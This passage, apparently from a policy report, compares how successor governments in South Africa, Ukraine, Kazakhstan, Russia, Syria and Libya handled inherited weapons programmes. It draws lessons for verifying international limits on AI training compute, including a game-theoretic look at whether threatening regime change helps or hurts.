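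Arms control depends more on whether the new government cooperates than on whether it is democratic. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them. A leader installed by a foreign state has to satisfy both that state and a population that may resent it.

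Imposed regime change also often leads to war. More than 40% of states that go through it have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Weapons can easily go missing in the confusion. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, looters got into the Tuwaitha nuclear site, and some emptied out uranium powder to store water in the barrels. Iraq's new government did accept the rules, joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009. But the war killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and Iraq turned out to have already given up its forbidden weapons.

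### South Africa disarmed before its regime fell

South Africa's white minority government secretly built six nuclear bombs and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to dismantle them. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in March 1993, 13 months before the first election open to all races.

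De Klerk had several reasons to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was in retreat, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation. Many people also suspected that the government did not want Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) to inherit nuclear weapons. If they were right, the regime's approaching end encouraged disarmament, but only because its rulers distrusted their successors.

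South Africa's government destroyed most of the bomb designs before it admitted that they existed, so inspectors relied on records from the enrichment plant. They compared how much uranium the plant could have produced with how much was left, and found no sign that any was missing. ANC governments have kept South Africa in the treaty but have refused American requests to give up the enriched uranium. Outside estimates put the amount at about 220 kg, which would be enough for several bombs. South Africa is still keeping the rule, because inspectors monitor this material.

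Some of the expertise also survived. In 2004 South African police seized equipment that a local engineering firm had built for Libya's secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the people involved had earlier supplied South Africa's own programme.

### The warheads outside Russia

The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus. By the end of 1996 all of them were in Russia.

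Ukraine demanded the most in return for giving up its nuclear weapons, but it could not easily have used them. Officials in Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to bypass them and maintain the warheads. It also badly needed foreign aid. Under a 1994 deal, Russia supplied reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States helped pay for dismantling the missiles and silos. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

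Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine, since the country would probably have lost Western aid in the 1990s and might have provoked Russia earlier. Still, a government asked to give up a powerful technology in return for written assurances will remember that such assurances did not protect Ukraine.

### Two heirs to one germ programme

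The Soviet biological weapons programme offers an unusually good comparison, because two successor states inherited parts of it and behaved very differently.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and ordered an end to the weapons programme. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's laboratories. Foreign experts visited several civilian institutes, but Russia never opened its military ones, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Russian officials demanded equal access to American and British sites, including those of drug companies, which did not want to expose trade secrets.

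Yeltsin had also put the armed forces in charge of reforming themselves. He chose Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons programme, to oversee compliance. Russian investigators later accused Kuntsevich of sending nerve agent ingredients to Syria. The United States says that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

Kazakhstan inherited a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk that could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war. Its government admitted American experts in 1995, and the United States later paid to dismantle the plant. Kazakhstan's army had no use for anthrax, and its government wanted American money and goodwill. In Russia, the Communist Party lost power, but the officers who ran the military laboratories kept their jobs.

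### Syria since Assad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Its president, Bashar al-Assad, agreed to disarm to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Foreign governments destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals he declared. But Assad had not declared everything. His forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018, and American airstrikes after each attack did not make him reveal the rest.

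Rebels led by Ahmad al-Sharaa overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to help inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and it has largely done so. By June 2026 it had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to its UN ambassador (cited in Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In May inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta.

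Progress then sped up. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting, records that in June Syria declared another production plant, a chemical for making nerve agents and two storage sites. In July the OPCW's members restored to Syria the treaty rights they had suspended in 2021, with Russia and the United States in favour. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first missile under OPCW verification, as Shatta (2026) reports in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

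Much work remains. The 42 bombs were empty, and inspectors had found chemical warfare agents in barrels buried elsewhere. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 sites that Syria had declared and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By May inspectors had visited just over 20. The same report describes an army investigation into 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had told the OPCW about the site.

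Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted the declaration would ever be completely accurate. He partly blamed Israel's airstrikes on chemical weapons sites soon after Assad's fall, which were meant to keep the weapons away from "radicals". The strikes may have destroyed some weapons, but they also made it harder to find out how many there had been.

Syria's new rulers had good reasons to cooperate. Assad had used chemical weapons mainly on rebel-held areas, and the evidence could help convict his officials. The new government also needed other countries to lift sanctions and help it rebuild. Sharaa took power by force, so Syria began to comply without first becoming a democracy. But the threat of force in 2013 had also achieved a lot. Assad appears to have given up far more chemical weapons, by weight, than inspectors have found since his fall.

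### Libya, before and after Gaddafi

Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States and wanted to end years of sanctions. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Scholars still disagree about which of these mattered most. American planes flew the key nuclear equipment out of Libya early in 2004.

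In 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi, NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. The new authorities discovered that he had cheated on chemical weapons too, by hiding artillery shells filled with mustard agent. They reported the shells and, with foreign help, finished destroying Libya's filled chemical munitions in early 2014.

Libya then split between rival governments. They still let foreign ships remove the last ingredients for chemical weapons in 2016, but the recognized government, though willing to cooperate, could not protect material in places it did not control. In 2023 international inspectors found that about 2.5 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate had gone missing from one such site. The armed force that held the area said it had found the drums of concentrate nearby.

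North Korean officials have often cited Gaddafi's death as proof that disarming invites attack. His death can't explain why North Korea built the bomb, because the country had already tested two by 2011, the year he died. The 2003 deal in which Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes also didn't promise him protection from his own people. But other dictators can see that he disarmed and that the governments he made the deal with bombed his army eight years later.

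### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Who held the material | Did they want outside help? | Had the threat gone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The outgoing government | Yes, to end its isolation | Mostly | Dismantled all its bombs |
| Ukraine | Ukrainian forces, without the launch codes | Yes, urgently | No | Gave up every warhead |
| Kazakhstan's anthrax plant | A new civilian government | Yes | Mostly | Opened it and had it dismantled |
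| Russia's military laboratories | The officers who had run them | Money, but not inspectors | Partly | Never opened them |
| Syria after Assad | Former rebels | Yes | No | Opening up, but not finished |
| Libya after Gaddafi | A weak government, then rival armed groups | Yes | Civil war replaced it | Destroyed its chemical weapons; lost track of some uranium |

A successor can disarm without feeling safe. Ukraine gave up its warheads although many Ukrainians feared Russia, and Syria has cooperated with inspectors while Israel was bombing it. Who held the material seems to matter more. In Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Syria, it ended up with people who could not use it or did not want it, and who could trade it for money or recognition. In Russia, it stayed with the people who had spent their careers building it. Six cases are too few to rule out other explanations, but they suggest that disarmament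 may depend on whether the organization that runs a forbidden programme survives the regime's fall.

A successor may also reverse its first decision. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers let most of the Shah's nuclear programme lapse. They revived it during their war with Iraq in the 1980s and secretly acquired enrichment technology. Syria's new government has been in power for only two years, and its relations with Israel could lead it to make a similar reversal.

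Argentina and Brazil give more reason for hope. Both had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty under military rule. After elected civilians took over in the 1980s, the two countries opened their plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. Relations had already begun to improve under the generals, so the progress wasn't all due to democracy. It probably helped that the two countries moved to civilian rule within a few years of each other, so neither had to trust a rival still run by its military.

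### What a successor would inherit in AI

Syria's new government inherited Assad's weapons and also Syria's obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, as the OPCW points out, survive a change of government. Inspectors also had over a decade of notes on what was wrong with Assad's declaration, so they knew what to ask for. If a government that had never accepted an AI limit fell, its successor would inherit no such obligation and would have no experienced inspectors to help it. States that want to benefit from a future collapse should therefore write precise rules and train inspectors now, even if the worst offenders don't join.

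The things a successor would have to account for are also different.

Inspectors could check South Africa's uranium stock against its production because uranium leaves a physical trail. Model weights leave no such trail, so even a fully cooperative successor government could not account for every copy. An official fleeing the collapsing regime could have taken one, or the old regime might already have given one to an ally.

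Chips are easier to count, but AI servers are expensive, so they would tempt looters much more than barrels of uranium powder did. If thieves took 1% of the computing power at a site the size of Huawei's Horinger campus, they would have about 800 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^24 operations in about five weeks. They would need a buyer who could connect and power the chips. Even so, guarding data centres during the first days of a collapse would probably be worth a lot of effort.

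Staff can leave as well. In the 1990s Western governments and Japan funded a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, so that they would not sell their skills to hostile states. AI researchers would need less help, because companies all over the world would hire them. They would be less likely to join a dangerous employer out of poverty, but their knowledge would spread faster.

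The biggest difference with AI is that a new government would want to keep most of what it inherited. Kazakhstan had no use for an anthrax factory, and Ukraine could do little with its warheads without the codes. But anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a powerful AI model, and a new government would want it for hospitals, factories and the army. The companies and research institutes that built it would probably survive the change of regime, much as Russia's military laboratories did.

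The successor would also face the same rivals. A democratic China would still have far less computing power than the United States, whose elected government rejects global rules for AI. Chinese voters might want to catch up as much as the Communist Party does. But Washington might trust a democratic China enough to ease its chip controls and share test results. In the repeated game, that would raise R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Regime change would then make an agreement easier to reach, but the two countries would still have to negotiate it.

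Better algorithms may undermine a limit on training compute within two to four years, so waiting for a regime to fall and its successor to accept the limit would take too long. The average autocracy has a 3.7% chance of collapsing each year, or about 14% over four years. If half of all successors accepted the limit, the chance of gaining a state's compliance through collapse in that time would be about 7%. The chance is probably lower for a regime as strong as China's.

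### Removing autocracies early

If AI could make autocracies nearly impossible to remove, someone might conclude that democracies should overthrow them before that happens. In his interview with Patel, Dario Amodei described the most interventionist view as "you just need to get rid of them from the beginning". He said he was exploring this view, which might prove right or too extreme. He endorsed only the weaker position that democracies should worry about authoritarian governments and try to limit their power.

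The argument resembles the one for bombing a reactor before it can produce bomb material. If the target is about to become much stronger, acting early is easier than waiting, but it is also hardest to know early on whether the danger is real. Some autocracies may never use AI well enough to become permanent, and others may fall on their own.

Imposing regime change would also be hardest in the states where it mattered most. Downes and Monten describe a paradox in which weak and poor states are the easiest targets for imposed regime change but the least likely to become democracies afterwards. Those states also have few advanced chips. The autocracies with the most computing power include China, which has nuclear weapons, and nobody has a plausible plan for overthrowing its government by force. The policy also wouldn't do anything about democracies that refuse AI safety norms.

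The main objection is that the threat of overthrow would change how autocracies behave long before anyone carried it out. Amodei raised this himself, saying that if democracies committed to overthrowing every authoritarian country, those countries would "take a bunch of actions now that could lead to instability". They might hide their AI projects, cooperate more closely with one another or build the forbidden systems faster. They would also have less reason to accept inspection, since inspectors might help an attacker find their leaders and data centres.

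The repeated game can show when this matters most. Suppose that a regime receives 3 units in each period if it keeps a limit on AI and 1 if it refuses the limit and others punish it. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the limit is worth 30 in total and refusing is worth 10. Now suppose that the regime thinks the forbidden AI would protect it completely, but that without it, foreigners would overthrow it with probability a in each period. If being overthrown is worth nothing:

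**value of keeping the limit = 3 / (1 − 0.9(1 − a))**

At a = 10%, keeping the limit is worth about 15.8, so the regime prefers to keep it. At 30% it is worth about 8.1, and the regime would rather accept punishment for ever. The two options are equal when a is about 22%. If the regime faced the same risk whether or not it kept the limit, keeping it would always be worth three times as much as accepting punishment. A threat of overthrow therefore harms bargaining most when rulers believe that the forbidden technology protects them, as North Korea's leaders say their bombs do.

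What often happens to dictators after they lose power makes the fear worse. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of leaders who ruled with little constraint from a party or army went into exile, went to prison or died soon after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. They suggest that a mediator who wants such a ruler to leave would probably have to offer safe exile.

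Supporters of early removal could answer that autocrats already expect foreign plots, so an open policy of removing them would add little. That may be true of Iran and North Korea, whose leaders have heard such threats for decades. It is less true of China, which has traded and negotiated with democracies since the 1970s and would have much more to lose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes military intervention, argues that forcible regime change makes other foreign policy tools less effective. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s is a good example.

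Democracies could instead promise not to use an AI agreement to overthrow anyone. After Libya, Ukraine and the American exit from the Iran deal, many governments would doubt that promise. China and Russia would depend on it less, because their nuclear weapons protect them from invasion. So they could accept AI inspectors at less risk than Gaddafi took, provided the inspections did not expose those weapons or help foreigners stir up a revolt.
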